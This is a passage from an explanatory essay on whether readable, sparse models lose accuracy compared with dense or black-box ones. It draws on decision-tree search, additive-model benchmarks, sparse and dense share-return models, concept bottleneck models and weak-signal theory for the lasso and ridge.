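There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten predictors from 100. Finding the best sparse model is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Ridge regression avoids this difficulty because it keeps all the predictors.

Breiman's procedure is called greedy because it chooses one split at a time. This avoids the full search but can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds, knowing about just one condition may not help predict the outcome, even though knowing about both is enough to determine it.

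Newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole. One of them, GOSDT (generalized optimal sparse decision trees), minimises the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, a split that adds one leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. The algorithm works out the lowest penalised error that any tree starting with certain splits could achieve. If that is higher than the penalised error of a tree it already has, it rules out all those trees without building them. A later version saves time by considering only the splits that a set of boosted trees used. It found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds.

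Scoring systems add up whole-number points, which also introduces rounding error. Weights of 1.4 and 0.6 both round to 1, even though one factor matters more than twice as much as the other. Multiplying both by five first gives 7 and 3, which keeps their ratio exactly. The FasterRisk algorithm finds good sparse models with fractional weights, then tries different multipliers before rounding.

Other programs list all the near-best models instead of returning one. TreeFARMS does this for sparse decision trees, so users can pick a tree that also meets other requirements, such as fairness or agreement with expert knowledge. Rudin and colleagues report that the traditional greedy method rarely produces one of these near-best trees, even after many runs on different samples.

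Independent tests are less favourable to optimal trees. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy ones but took about 100 times as long to build and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The researchers tuned both methods and limited the greedy trees to six levels. They allowed at most 300 seconds for the final fit, so a longer search might have helped GOSDT.

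### What benchmarks on many datasets found

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. This supports only the weaker claim that the loss is small.

More recent studies mostly test additive models and find them nearly as accurate as black boxes. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared methods on ten datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that build their curves from many small trees, were among the most accurate, along with boosted trees. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found no significant average difference in performance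 between additive models and neural networks. Other studies have found that tree ensembles do better than neural networks on tabular data, so neural networks are not the strongest competitor.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding comparison from *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026). That study tested seven kinds of additive model against five black-box models, including three tree ensembles, on 20 datasets. The additive models were competitive, which Billa and colleagues regard as strong evidence against a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

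Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked in the top third of roughly 30 methods, but it needed a term for every pair of features as well as one for each feature. Versions without the pair terms did worse on the datasets tested. With 20 features, a reader would have to check 190 surfaces, one for each pair, in addition to 20 curves. On 40 datasets altered so that the test cases came from a region missing from the training data, the model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a leading method based on boosted trees.

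Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of readable models, testing 16 methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results can't show how much requiring readability reduces accuracy, but they show which readable models are more accurate than others. On the 137 datasets where the outcome was a quantity, explainable boosting machines ranked first, and symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, was close behind. Linear models and single decision trees did clearly worse. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and most other methods were hard to tell apart.

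These results support Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged readable models by weak examples such as linear models and greedy trees. They also show that the type of readable model matters more when the outcome is a quantity. In *FlagGAM* (2026), for example, an additive model made of simple rules predicted Californian house prices and wine quality more accurately than a linear model, but less accurately than tree ensembles or explainable boosting machines.

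Symbolic regression did very well on small samples but relatively worse on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short even when the data could support more detail, and longer searches didn't help. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method penalises length too heavily. The weaker results on larger samples are what one would expect if simplicity mainly protects against overfitting, which is less of a risk with more data.

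### What counts as readable, and where the argument stops

How much a readability requirement reduces accuracy depends on which models count as readable. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Rudin whether simplicity and interpretability should be separate ideas. He pointed out that in opinion polling, a model that adjusts for respondents' education is more complicated than one that doesn't, but easier to explain. Rudin agreed and said her definition of interpretability depends entirely on the field. She recommends sparse models for medicine, criminal justice and energy reliability, but also considers some neural networks for images interpretable.

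A broad definition of "simple" makes it easier to claim that simple models lose no accuracy, because adding models to a group can't make its best model worse. In the 2025 paper, Rudin describes simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a piece of paper. The credit model with 11 curves meets that standard. An additive model with 190 surfaces doesn't, so its good results are evidence that models with readable terms lose little accuracy, but not that short models lose little.

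Rudin limits her claim to noisy outcomes. Whether a photograph contains a chair does not vary by chance, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks of this kind. Even a successful attempt to simplify an image model may slightly reduce its accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on one of her talks, her team's simpler model for predicting breast cancer from mammograms performed "nearly as well" as the black box it replaced.

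The same reasoning implies a tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy for after-the-fact explanations. A simple model that imitates a complex one is fitted to that model's outputs, which contain no randomness. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect the imitation to become less accurate as it gets simpler, even where a simple model fitted to the real outcomes would be as accurate as the complex one.

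Noise alone can't make short models competitive, though. Share returns are very noisy, yet the largest models that Didisheim and colleagues tested had the highest Sharpe ratios. Rudin's argument also requires simple functions to approximate complex ones well, which they can't do when an outcome depends on a hundred small, unrelated influences, even if many dense models predict it equally well.

That condition is much easier to meet with a few dozen meaningful columns than with the millions of variants in a genome or the pixels of an image. In the credit data, each column already summarized someone's borrowing, and one was itself an estimate of risk. Much of the information had therefore been combined before anyone fitted a model.

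## The view that the cost depends on how the inputs are described

If the credit data had listed every payment instead of providing summaries, an analyst would have had at least as much information, but a tree with seven leaves would probably have been useless. Some researchers therefore argue that the number of terms a good model needs depends on which terms are available.

For example, one second of a pure tone at CD quality consists of 44,100 measurements, nearly all of them nonzero. Describing the same second by frequency takes only one term, a wave with a certain pitch, strength and starting point. A click can be a single nonzero measurement, but describing it by frequency takes waves of every frequency. Both descriptions contain the same information, and neither is sparser for all sounds.

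### Rotating the predictors

Regression works the same way. Suppose an outcome equals 3x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are a pupil's marks in two exams. We can replace the marks with their sum and their difference, dividing each by √2 so that the change is a rotation of the axes. The outcome is now 4.24 times the rescaled sum, and the difference has no weight. The predictions are unchanged, and so is the ridge penalty, since the squared weights add up to 18 in both cases. But the lasso's penalty drops from 6 to 4.24, so its results depend on which description the analyst starts with.

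Kolesár and colleagues point out that for any set of weights, some rotation of the predictors leaves just one weight nonzero, and another makes them all equal. But they calculate that with 50 or more predictors, a random rotation has a chance of less than about 10⁻²¹ of producing weights that are even approximately sparse.

Everyday choices about how to code the inputs matter too. Suppose a risk stays level until age 60 and then jumps. A model that has an indicator for each year of age and compares everyone with 20-year-olds needs a separate weight for age 60 and for every age above it. A single indicator for being 60 or over replaces them all and is easier to read. Analysts rarely discuss such choices. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed 47 papers that used methods assuming sparsity, and in 76% of them they couldn't tell what form the control variables took.

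Kolesár and colleagues reanalyzed one study of whether the deaths of semiskilled white soldiers in the Second World War helped Black workers in the American South move into semiskilled jobs. They changed only the baseline state and year and which redundant columns they dropped. The estimate that relied on sparsity ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, while least squares gave 0.12 every time. Because the study estimates a causal effect, these results show how unstable the selection of predictors can be, but they don't measure any loss of predictive accuracy.

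### Share returns in 50 characteristics or ten components

Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2017) found a similar dependence in share returns in *Shrinking the Cross Section*. They estimated the pricing kernel from 50 portfolios, each based on a company characteristic that earlier researchers had linked to returns, such as return on equity or past performance. They then estimated it again from the principal components of the portfolios' returns.

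Their method has a lasso penalty, which controls the number of terms, and a second penalty that shrinks the weights. When they use only the second penalty, the weight on each component is

shrunk weight = d / (d + γ) × unshrunk weight

where d is the component's variance and γ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With γ = 1, a component with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. The reasoning is economic. A portfolio with a high average return and hardly any risk would be almost free money, and traders would quickly compete it away. If past data seems to contain one, it is probably a fluke.

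Kozak and colleagues used cross-validation over three periods to measure how well each model explained average returns. With the original characteristics, the best models used essentially all 50, and forcing weights to zero made the results much worse. With components, four did quite well and ten came close to the best result. They found the same contrast in a second set of 80 portfolios and after adding more than a thousand powers and interactions of the characteristics. In the 2020 journal version, they still concluded that a few characteristics are not enough. Dickerson and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

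Components need fewer terms because each one can average several related measures. In theory, a company's expected return may depend on a few things, such as its expected profitability, but investors can't observe expected profits directly and have to combine many imperfect clues. For example, book value, dividends and cash flow, each relative to the share price, all help show whether a share is cheap. A model limited to a short list of characteristics can use only one of these measures and loses the information the others add.

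This average is only sometimes readable. Kozak and colleagues also tried their method on 25 portfolios of companies grouped by size and by book value relative to price. A single component came close to the best result there, and it closely tracked a factor investors already knew, the return on cheap shares minus the return on expensive ones. With the 50 characteristics, each component is a mixture of all 50, so a reader checking a four-component model must go through 200 numbers. A few components are also not always enough, as Didisheim and colleagues found with their 360,000 factors.

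### Basis pursuit over 432 million factors

A modeller can select from a long list of factors instead of compressing it. In the September 2026 version of *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Nima Afsharhajari and Jonathan Yu-Meng Li of the University of Ottawa distinguish between limiting the list of candidate factors and limiting how many end up in the model, and they limit only the number in the model. They generate the candidates the same way as Didisheim and colleagues' dense model, by taking sines and cosines of random mixtures of 130 company characteristics.

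In the training data, the aim is a portfolio with the same positive return every month, because a steady return carries no risk and so gives the highest possible Sharpe ratio. If wⱼ is the weight on factor j and Fₜⱼ is that factor's return in month t, the requirement is

Σⱼ wⱼFₜⱼ = 1 in every training month t

With many more factors than months, infinitely many sets of weights meet it. The sparse and dense methods differ only in which set they pick:

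Basis pursuit (sparse): the weights with the smallest Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Ridgeless regression (dense): the weights with the smallest Σⱼ wⱼ²

Basis pursuit is the limit of the lasso as its penalty goes to zero. Suppose there is one training month, in which two factors return 0.1 and 0.2, and the weighted returns must sum to 1. Basis pursuit gives the factors weights of 0 and 5, because using only the second factor reaches 1 with the least total weight. Ridgeless regression gives them weights of 2 and 4. One month gives one equation, which one factor is enough to solve. Basis pursuit always has a solution with no more active factors than training months. Afsharhajari and Li train on 180 months, so at most 180 factors are active, however many candidates there are.

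The search is the hard part because the full problem has 864 million variables, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight on each of the 432 million candidate factors. Afsharhajari and Li first solve the problem for a small working set of factors. The solution implies a value for each of the 180 monthly equations, which they use to calculate whether any factor outside the set would reduce the total weight. They add promising factors and solve again until no outside factor would help. They then have the best solution for the entire list.

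They tested lists of different lengths, from 18 factors to 432 million, on returns from 1993 to 2022. For each length they averaged the results over 30 random sets of factors. The dense model did better with shorter lists and was still ahead at 180,000 factors, or 1,000 per training month, the highest ratio Didisheim and colleagues had tried. Beyond that point the dense model's performance largely levelled off while the sparse model's improved overall. At 432 million factors, the sparse model had a Sharpe ratio of about 3.59, compared with about 3.53 for the dense model, and a lower pricing error.

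The lead of 0.06 in Sharpe ratio is less than 2%. If the 360 monthly returns were independent and normally distributed, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio this high would be about 0.2. The two portfolios probably rise and fall together, which would make the difference between their ratios more certain than either ratio, but the difference is still very small. The sparse portfolio was also more volatile and lost more on average in its worst 10% of months.

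The dense model could have been stronger too. Its only shrinkage came from choosing the smallest weights, and it was trained on 180 months of data, whereas Didisheim and colleagues' ridge model used 360 months and reached 3.7 over nearly the same period. I therefore read the result as a near tie, which is still remarkable for a model with so few active factors.

The change in ranking also occurred with training windows of 60 and 12 months, as well as 180, although with 12 months the order fluctuated among the longest lists. With 60 months, which allowed at most 60 active factors, the sparse model's Sharpe ratio peaked at about 3.2.

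Afsharhajari and Li also offer a theory of why longer lists favour selection. Ridgeless regression sets each factor's weight entirely from its returns in the training months, so two factors with the same history get the same weight. Basis pursuit can favour one of them, which raises the average return if that factor goes on to earn more. But their theorem assumes that the favoured factors earn more, so only the test results can support this explanation.

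### Sparse and still unreadable

The model is still not readable. An active factor might buy or sell each company according to the sine of a sum of 130 terms, such as 0.3 times the company's size ranking and -1.2 times its cash-holdings ranking. Writing out 180 factors could take 23,400 random numbers, not counting the weights, and the model reselects its factors every month.

Selecting fewer factors didn't reduce the number of characteristics that mattered, either. Afsharhajari and Li measured how strongly each portfolio responded to each of the 130 characteristics. If all mattered equally, each would account for 0.77% of the total. In the dense model, a share's return over the previous month accounted for 2.17%. In the sparse model, the largest figure was 1.15%, and influence was generally spread more evenly. A list of the characteristics that drove the decisions would therefore be shorter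 for the dense model.

Sparsity means little without a limit on what counts as a term. A neural network with billions of weights is a one-term model if the term can be the network's own output. To reduce the accuracy lost to readability, a new description of the inputs has to shorten the model while using terms that people understand. The indicator for being 60 or over does both, while the random waves reduce the number of terms but are hard for people to understand.

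### Learning features that people can name

Concept bottleneck models try to learn such features, mostly for images. One part of the model turns a picture into scores for concepts such as "has wings", and another predicts the class from those scores, usually with a weighted sum. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in the training pictures. Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, describe a later method that doesn't:

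1. A language model proposes concepts for each class. The software removes any that are too long, too similar to each other or too close to the name of a class.
2. CLIP, a pair of neural networks that score how well a phrase fits a picture, rates every training picture on every concept. The method trains a layer with one output per concept to reproduce the pattern of these ratings.
3. A mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties then produces a sparse weighted sum of the concepts for each class.

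The network that calculates the scores is still too complicated to follow. But a reader can check whether the bird has wings by looking at the picture, which isn't possible with a random wave.

Javadi and colleagues acknowledge that concept models have generally been less accurate than black boxes. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured the gap on five image datasets. Their dense classifier was a weighted sum of all 512 numbers that CLIP produces for an image. They compared it with an ordinary concept model, the same kind of model using random dictionary phrases, and their own design, which arranges the concepts in a decision tree.

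| Images | Dense classifier | Named concepts | Random phrases | Tree of named concepts | Concepts used per class in the tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 7 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 77.5% | 71.0% | 68.5% | 72.3% | 55 |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 95.0% | 84.6% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 46 |
| 200 bird species (CUB-200) | 71.7% | 65.1% | 52.2% | 65.7% | 109 |
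| 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 75.3% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 92 |

The tree was between 3 and 10 points less accurate than the dense classifier. The loss came almost entirely from the concepts. When Wang and Paschke kept the tree but let it use all of CLIP's numbers, its accuracy was within a point of the dense classifier's on the three datasets they tried. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly argues that the chosen set of concepts limits how far such models can avoid the tradeoff. Better concepts might therefore reduce the loss, as this view predicts.

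More worryingly, replacing meaningful phrases with random, irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points. Each concept score is a different mixture of CLIP's 512 numbers, so a model with enough scores can recover most of the original information whatever the concepts are called, which researchers call leakage. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, an ordinary concept model classified a cat partly by its scores for "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", so the concept names were misleading even though the weighted sum showed exactly how the model calculated its answer.

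Wang and Paschke's tree reduces leakage by first separating broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and then using only concepts from the relevant branch. When random phrases replaced the concepts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 76.5%, which suggests that it had depended much more on what the concepts meant. It still made mistakes about what was in a picture, such as detecting "orange streaks" on a kingfisher that had none.

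Other researchers name the features only after a model has found them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a dense set of numbers as a few active features from a large dictionary. *AnyBottle* (2026) selected concepts from such a dictionary and matched or beat the accuracy of the black box it learned from on all six datasets. On five of them, it needed between a sixtieth and a sixteenth as many concepts as an ordinary linear classifier using the same dictionary. On the sixth, a dataset of skin lesions, it needed half of the dictionary's active features.

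The number of concepts needed varies between studies. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three datasets nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts, and 50 already gave reasonable results. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), the standard dense model was the most accurate on every dataset, and its plain sparse version did poorly. *FaCT* (2025) found that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose with the number of concepts active in each picture. However, far fewer concepts accounted for 80% of the evidence in favour of a class, so a short explanation could cover most of that evidence even when the model used many more concepts.

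Learning sparse features from the start may reduce accuracy less than extracting them later. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP after expanding its output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and setting every negative value to zero. Only 0.66% of the features were active on average, yet the sparse version averaged 75.6% on six standard classification tests, against 75.1% for a dense version. An existing sparse autoencoder, which other researchers had added to a finished CLIP model, lost one or two points on the same kinds of test. The sparse version was worse at matching pictures with captions, ranking the right picture first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the dense version.

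Qin and colleagues also found that pictures that activated the same feature were more alike than they were with existing autoencoders. This suggests that the features are more coherent, though it doesn't test whether people can understand them. And 0.66% of 55,296 features is still a long list. On ImageNet pictures, about 470 features were active at once on average, compared with 768 numbers in the dense version.

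## Whether noise favours few predictors or many

Even an analyst who describes the inputs well has to estimate the weights from noisy data. Rudin and her co-authors argue that noise makes simple models sufficient because it removes the advantage of flexible ones. But theorists who study weak signals argue that noise hides which predictors matter, so a model predicts better if it gives a little weight to all of them. A small calculation shows how each argument can be correct.

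### A thousand effects measured with noise

Suppose 1,000 predictors each have an unknown effect on an outcome. The data gives an estimate of each effect, with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Consider two worlds, in each of which the squares of the true effects add up to 250. In the dense world, every effect has size 0.5, with a random sign. In the sparse world, ten effects have size 5 and the other 990 are zero.

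We can score a method by its total squared error over the 1,000 effects. If the predictors are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, this total also equals the model's expected squared error on new cases minus that of a model with the true weights.

Guessing zero for every effect gives an error of 250 in both worlds. Using the raw estimates gives 1,000 on average, which is four times worse. Ridge regression in this setting multiplies every estimate by the same factor c, and the expected error is

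1000c² + 250(1 − c)²

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the lost signal. The best factor is 250/1,250, or 0.2, which gives 40 + 160 = 200. Only the total signal appears in the formula, so common shrinkage does equally well in both worlds and gains nothing from sparsity.

Now suppose the analyst keeps the ten largest estimates and sets the rest to zero. In the sparse world, the error would average 10 if these were always the estimates of the ten real effects. In a little under half of samples, however, at least one of the 990 flukes is larger than the smallest estimate of a real effect. Each such mistake adds about 34, which raises the average error to about 28. In the dense world, discarding 990 effects contributes 247.5 to the error. The ten estimates that are kept are mostly the largest because of extreme noise, and they are typically off by about 2.7, which adds another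 75. The total is roughly 320, which is worse than ignoring the data.

The lasso is gentler because it also shrinks the estimates it keeps. The table gives its error with the best possible penalty in each world.

| Method | Dense world (1,000 effects of 0.5) | Sparse world (ten effects of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the raw estimates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guess zero | 250 | 250 |
| Multiply everything by 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
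| Lasso, best penalty | about 247 | about 61 |
| Keep the ten largest | about 320 | about 28 |

In the dense case, selecting predictors better can't make a ten-term model accurate. Even if it were given ten of the true effects, its error would still be 247.5.

Sparsity alone doesn't make selection work, either. If the ten real effects in the sparse world had size 1 instead of 5, guessing zero for every effect would give an error of 10. Keeping the ten largest estimates would give about 92, since on average more than nine of them would be flukes. Multiplying all the estimates by the best common factor would give 9.9. Shrinkage would therefore have the lowest error even though 99% of the effects are zero, but it would be only 1% better than guessing zero.

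### Weak signals in theory and in six datasets

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, prove that something similar happens in regression. They call signals weak when the forecast that ignores every predictor is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its error to the lowest achievable error, excluding noise in the outcome, approaches one as the sample grows. The number of predictors must grow at least in proportion to the number of observations, and the true weights may be mostly zero or mostly nonzero.

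Ridge still beats the zero forecast in this setting, by a margin too small for the ratio to show. With the constants in the problem set to one, the difference between the two errors, suitably magnified, approaches

1/λ² − 2/λ

where λ is a rescaled penalty. The difference is −1 at the best penalty, λ = 1, and stays negative for every penalty above half of that. Shrinking too much therefore sacrifices part of a small gain, while shrinking too little can do real damage. At λ = 0.25 the difference is +8, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Ridgeless regression consequently does worse than forecasting zero, and so does any other linear method that fits the training data exactly, including basis pursuit. (Both methods reached high Sharpe ratios on share factors, but multiplying all of a portfolio's weights by ten leaves its Sharpe ratio unchanged, whereas squared error penalises weights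 that are too large.)

With probability approaching one, the lasso does not beat the zero forecast at any penalty. A penalty low enough to let in the real predictors also lets in irrelevant ones, whose weights are pure noise. The lasso improves as the penalty rises, until it has dropped every predictor and become the zero forecast.

Shen and Xiu simulated 500 observations of 300 predictors, about 60 of which affected the outcome. When the predictors explained 5% of the variation, ridge beat the zero forecast in most of 1,000 runs. The lasso's median gain was exactly zero, and in 36% of runs cross-validation chose a penalty that removed every predictor. When the same kind of predictors explained 50%, both methods beat zero and the lasso had the larger median gain. Explanatory power as low as in the first case is not unusual in economics. In leading journals in 2022, a quarter of R² values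 were below 9.7% in economics articles and below 5.8% in finance articles.

They also compared methods on versions of the six economic datasets that Giannone and colleagues analysed, using a larger set of 920 predictors for individual share returns. The table gives out-of-sample R², in percent, relative to a benchmark forecast.

| Outcome | Benchmark | Ridge | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees |
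|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly market return | Past average | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 |
| Monthly share returns | Zero | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Industrial production | Past average | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 |
| Industrial production | Its own past growth | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 |
| Growth by country | Average | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 |
| Murder rates | As in Giannone and colleagues | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 |
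| Court rulings | Average | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 |
| Court rulings | Two facts about the caseload | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 |

Ridge did better than the lasso everywhere except on industrial production, where they did about equally well. Random forests beat boosted trees in every row. Shen and Xiu suspect that both results have the same cause, because in their weak-signal simulation the forests used all 300 predictors and the boosted trees used about 28.

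Some of these leads are fragile. Across different splits of the data, ridge's 0.48% on murder rates had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, and its 1.89% on court rulings had a standard deviation of 3.09 points. The lasso's failure on country growth came mostly from a few extreme splits; without them its R² was −0.56%.

Giannone and colleagues took the success of models with many predictors as evidence that economic data is rarely sparse. Shen and Xiu reply that ridge can beat the lasso even when most true weights are zero, if the rest are weak. The murder data, the one clearly sparse case in the earlier analysis, may look sparse only because no single predictor is strong enough to stand out. Comparing ridge with the lasso therefore can't reveal how many predictors matter, but it can still show which method forecasts better, and so how much accuracy is lost by requiring readability.

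The court rulings give some support to short models. Ridge had an R² of 26% when the benchmark was a simple average. But once the benchmark included whether a circuit had any relevant cases that year and how many it decided, all the other predictors together added about 2% with ridge and 3% with a random forest. Someone who already knew the two strong predictors could use a very short model and lose little accuracy. Shen and Xiu prove that, in cases like this, an analyst can leave the known strong predictors unpenalised and use ridge on the rest to improve accuracy further.

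Whether such a gain is worth having depends on the field. On share returns, a strategy of buying the tenth of shares with the highest ridge forecasts and selling the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.64, even though ridge's R² was only 0.19%. An improvement of that size in a model of loan defaults would probably fall within the five-point margin that Semenova, Rudin and Parr allowed.

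### How strong an effect must be before selection works

Statisticians often compare methods by their largest expected error over all truths of a given kind. The lowest value that any method can achieve for this error is called the minimax risk. If at most k of n effects are nonzero, and k is a small fraction of n, then in classical theory keeping only large estimates is close to minimax, and so is the lasso's rule. But Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, noticed that both rules can do worse than common shrinkage in simulations with a lot of noise. Classical theory doesn't account for this because it places no limit on the strength of the effects, so the effects in its worst case are always fairly strong.

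Guo and colleagues therefore studied the model from the worked example, but limited the average strength of the nonzero effects relative to the noise. The critical strength is of the order of √log(n/k), where log is the natural logarithm. There is one real effect for every n/k candidates, and the largest of that many random errors is about this size, so a weaker effect will usually have a random error of similar size among those candidates. With ten real effects among 1,000 candidates, the formula gives √log(100), or about 2.1. Effects of size 5 are well above this, and effects of size 1 are well below it.

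Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, extended the theory to regression with independent predictors. They found three ranges:

- When the effects are much weaker than the noise, ridge is optimal, even though it keeps every predictor and the truth is sparse.
- When the effects are stronger than the noise but below the critical strength, a mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties is close to optimal.
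- Above the critical strength, switching between the lasso and the best subset of k predictors is optimal.

Below the critical strength, the worst-case error of best-subset selection grows without bound relative to the minimax risk as the problem gets larger. Finding the subset that fits the training data best, as the search algorithms described earlier try to do, doesn't help if noise determines which subset that is. In simulations with 500 observations and 500 or 1,000 predictors, ridge, the mixture and the lasso each performed best in the expected range. The researchers could compute best-subset selection only in smaller problems, where it performed best when there was very little noise and deteriorated quickly as noise increased.

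These theorems show which method is best, but the differences can be tiny. In the weakest range, ridge improves on guessing zero by a fraction of about (k/n) × strength². For ten effects of size 1 among 1,000, that is the 1% calculated above. Even with ten effects of size 2, close to the critical strength, no method would do much better than guessing zero, which gives an error of 40, compared with 38.5 for common shrinkage and 36.6 for the best lasso.

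### The bet on sparsity

*Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) recounts that Friedman and colleagues advised analysts in 2004 to "bet on sparsity". They recommended methods that work well when few predictors matter, arguing that every method struggles when many do. By this argument, analysts can choose the lasso without knowing which is the case, because they stand to gain much if few predictors matter and lose little if many do.

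*The Simulator* (2016) reran the kind of simulation behind this advice. The lasso did much better than ridge when few predictors mattered. Ridge did slightly better when many mattered, but neither method did particularly well. The worked example has the same asymmetry. The lasso's error is 139 lower than that of common shrinkage in the sparse world and only 47 higher in the dense one, so the lasso is the better choice if the two worlds seem equally likely.

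The bet on sparsity is worse for someone with reason to expect many small effects, or who can profit from a slight improvement, as investors can. How well it works also depends on how strict the selection is. With a high penalty the lasso can simply predict zero, whereas a rule that requires ten predictors will include ten even if all of them are flukes. A version of the principle quoted in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) assumes that the truth is sparse "in the chosen bases", so the bet also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs.

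### What decides between the two arguments

The strength of each effect matters more than the total. Short models do well if a few effects are clearly above the critical strength and the rest add little. If the same total is divided among hundreds of unrelated effects, a short model misses nearly all of it. More candidates also produce larger flukes, which raises the critical strength, but slowly. Ten real effects among a million candidates would need to be only about 1.6 times as strong as ten among 1,000. Selection is much easier with the few dozen meaningful columns typical of Rudin's examples.

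Noise reduces how much accuracy a short model loses, as Rudin's side maintains. If the standard deviation of the errors in the dense world were 3 instead of 1, the best common shrinkage would have an error of 243, and its lead over guessing zero would fall from 50 to 7. But the gap closes only because the dense model learns less. Of the ways Semenova and colleagues expect analysts to simplify when data is noisy, only a stronger penalty would help in the dense world. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, though they think most real tables are not like that.

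A larger sample makes the sparse and dense worlds easier to tell apart. The errors in the estimates shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as much data would reduce their standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. Common shrinkage would then have an error of about 9.6 in either world. Keeping the ten largest estimates would have an error of 0.1 in the sparse world but still about 248 in the dense one. With more data, a ten-term rule therefore has almost no error where the truth is sparse, but does much worse relative to common shrinkage where it is dense. More data can also make selection work when the real effects are few and weak. With 25 times as much data, ten effects of size 1 would be as easy to find as ten effects of size 5 were before. That much data may not exist. The dataset on yearly market returns has 74 observations and grows by one a year.

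Dense problems need more data than sparse ones. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* notes that the error in a dense problem often vanishes only if the ratio of observations to predictors grows without limit, while in a sparse problem it can vanish even when predictors outnumber observations. The claim that no method does well in dense problems therefore applies when data are scarce.

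Selecting predictors can reduce accuracy even when the sample is large. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) proves that if a method reliably sets irrelevant weights to zero in large samples, its worst-case error, relative to the precision such samples allow, becomes as bad as it can be. More data will eventually reveal any particular effect, but at every sample size some possible effects are too small to detect reliably, and the method will tend to drop them.

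When predictors are correlated, a short model can be almost as accurate as the ideal model, even if the ideal model uses every predictor. Suppose all 1,000 predictors are noisy measures of one hidden quantity with a variance of 1, and each measure has an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The ideal model gives every measure equal weight. The average of k measures captures 1/(1 + 0.25/k) of the variation in the hidden quantity, which is 80% for one measure, 97.6% for ten and 99.98% for all 1,000.

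Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, prove that when a few hidden factors drive both the predictors and the outcome, a bound on the lasso's prediction error falls as predictors are added, because each one adds information about the factors. The bound rises with the number of factors. In simulations with three factors, 100 observations and up to 10,000 predictors, the lasso's predictions improved as predictors were added, while its estimates of the individual weights got worse.

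This doesn't contradict Shen and Xiu, because their theorems assume that no small set of common factors dominates the predictors. Share returns may lie between these extremes, since Didisheim and colleagues found that 25 components of their factors captured much, but not all, of the achievable Sharpe ratio.

Where a few hidden factors do dominate, several different short lists of predictors can be about equally accurate. Bratsberg and colleagues found such lists with no predictors in common, in simulations and in breast cancer data.

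## Whether large models of market returns beat a short rule

The return on the whole stock market is hard for any of these methods to predict, because there is only one new observation a month and most of the movement is noise. In 2008 the economists Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested the standard predictors and concluded that they would not have helped an investor to time the market. Some years later, a model with 12,000 terms, fitted to only 12 months of data at a time, seemed to succeed with the same predictors. In the dispute that followed, one critic found a one-line rule that performed at least as well.

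### Twelve thousand features from 15 predictors

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; *Journal of Finance* version, January 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou forecast the next month's return on a broad index of American shares. They started with 14 of Goyal and Welch's predictors, including the ratio of dividends to prices, inflation and the Treasury bill yield, and added the market's latest monthly return.

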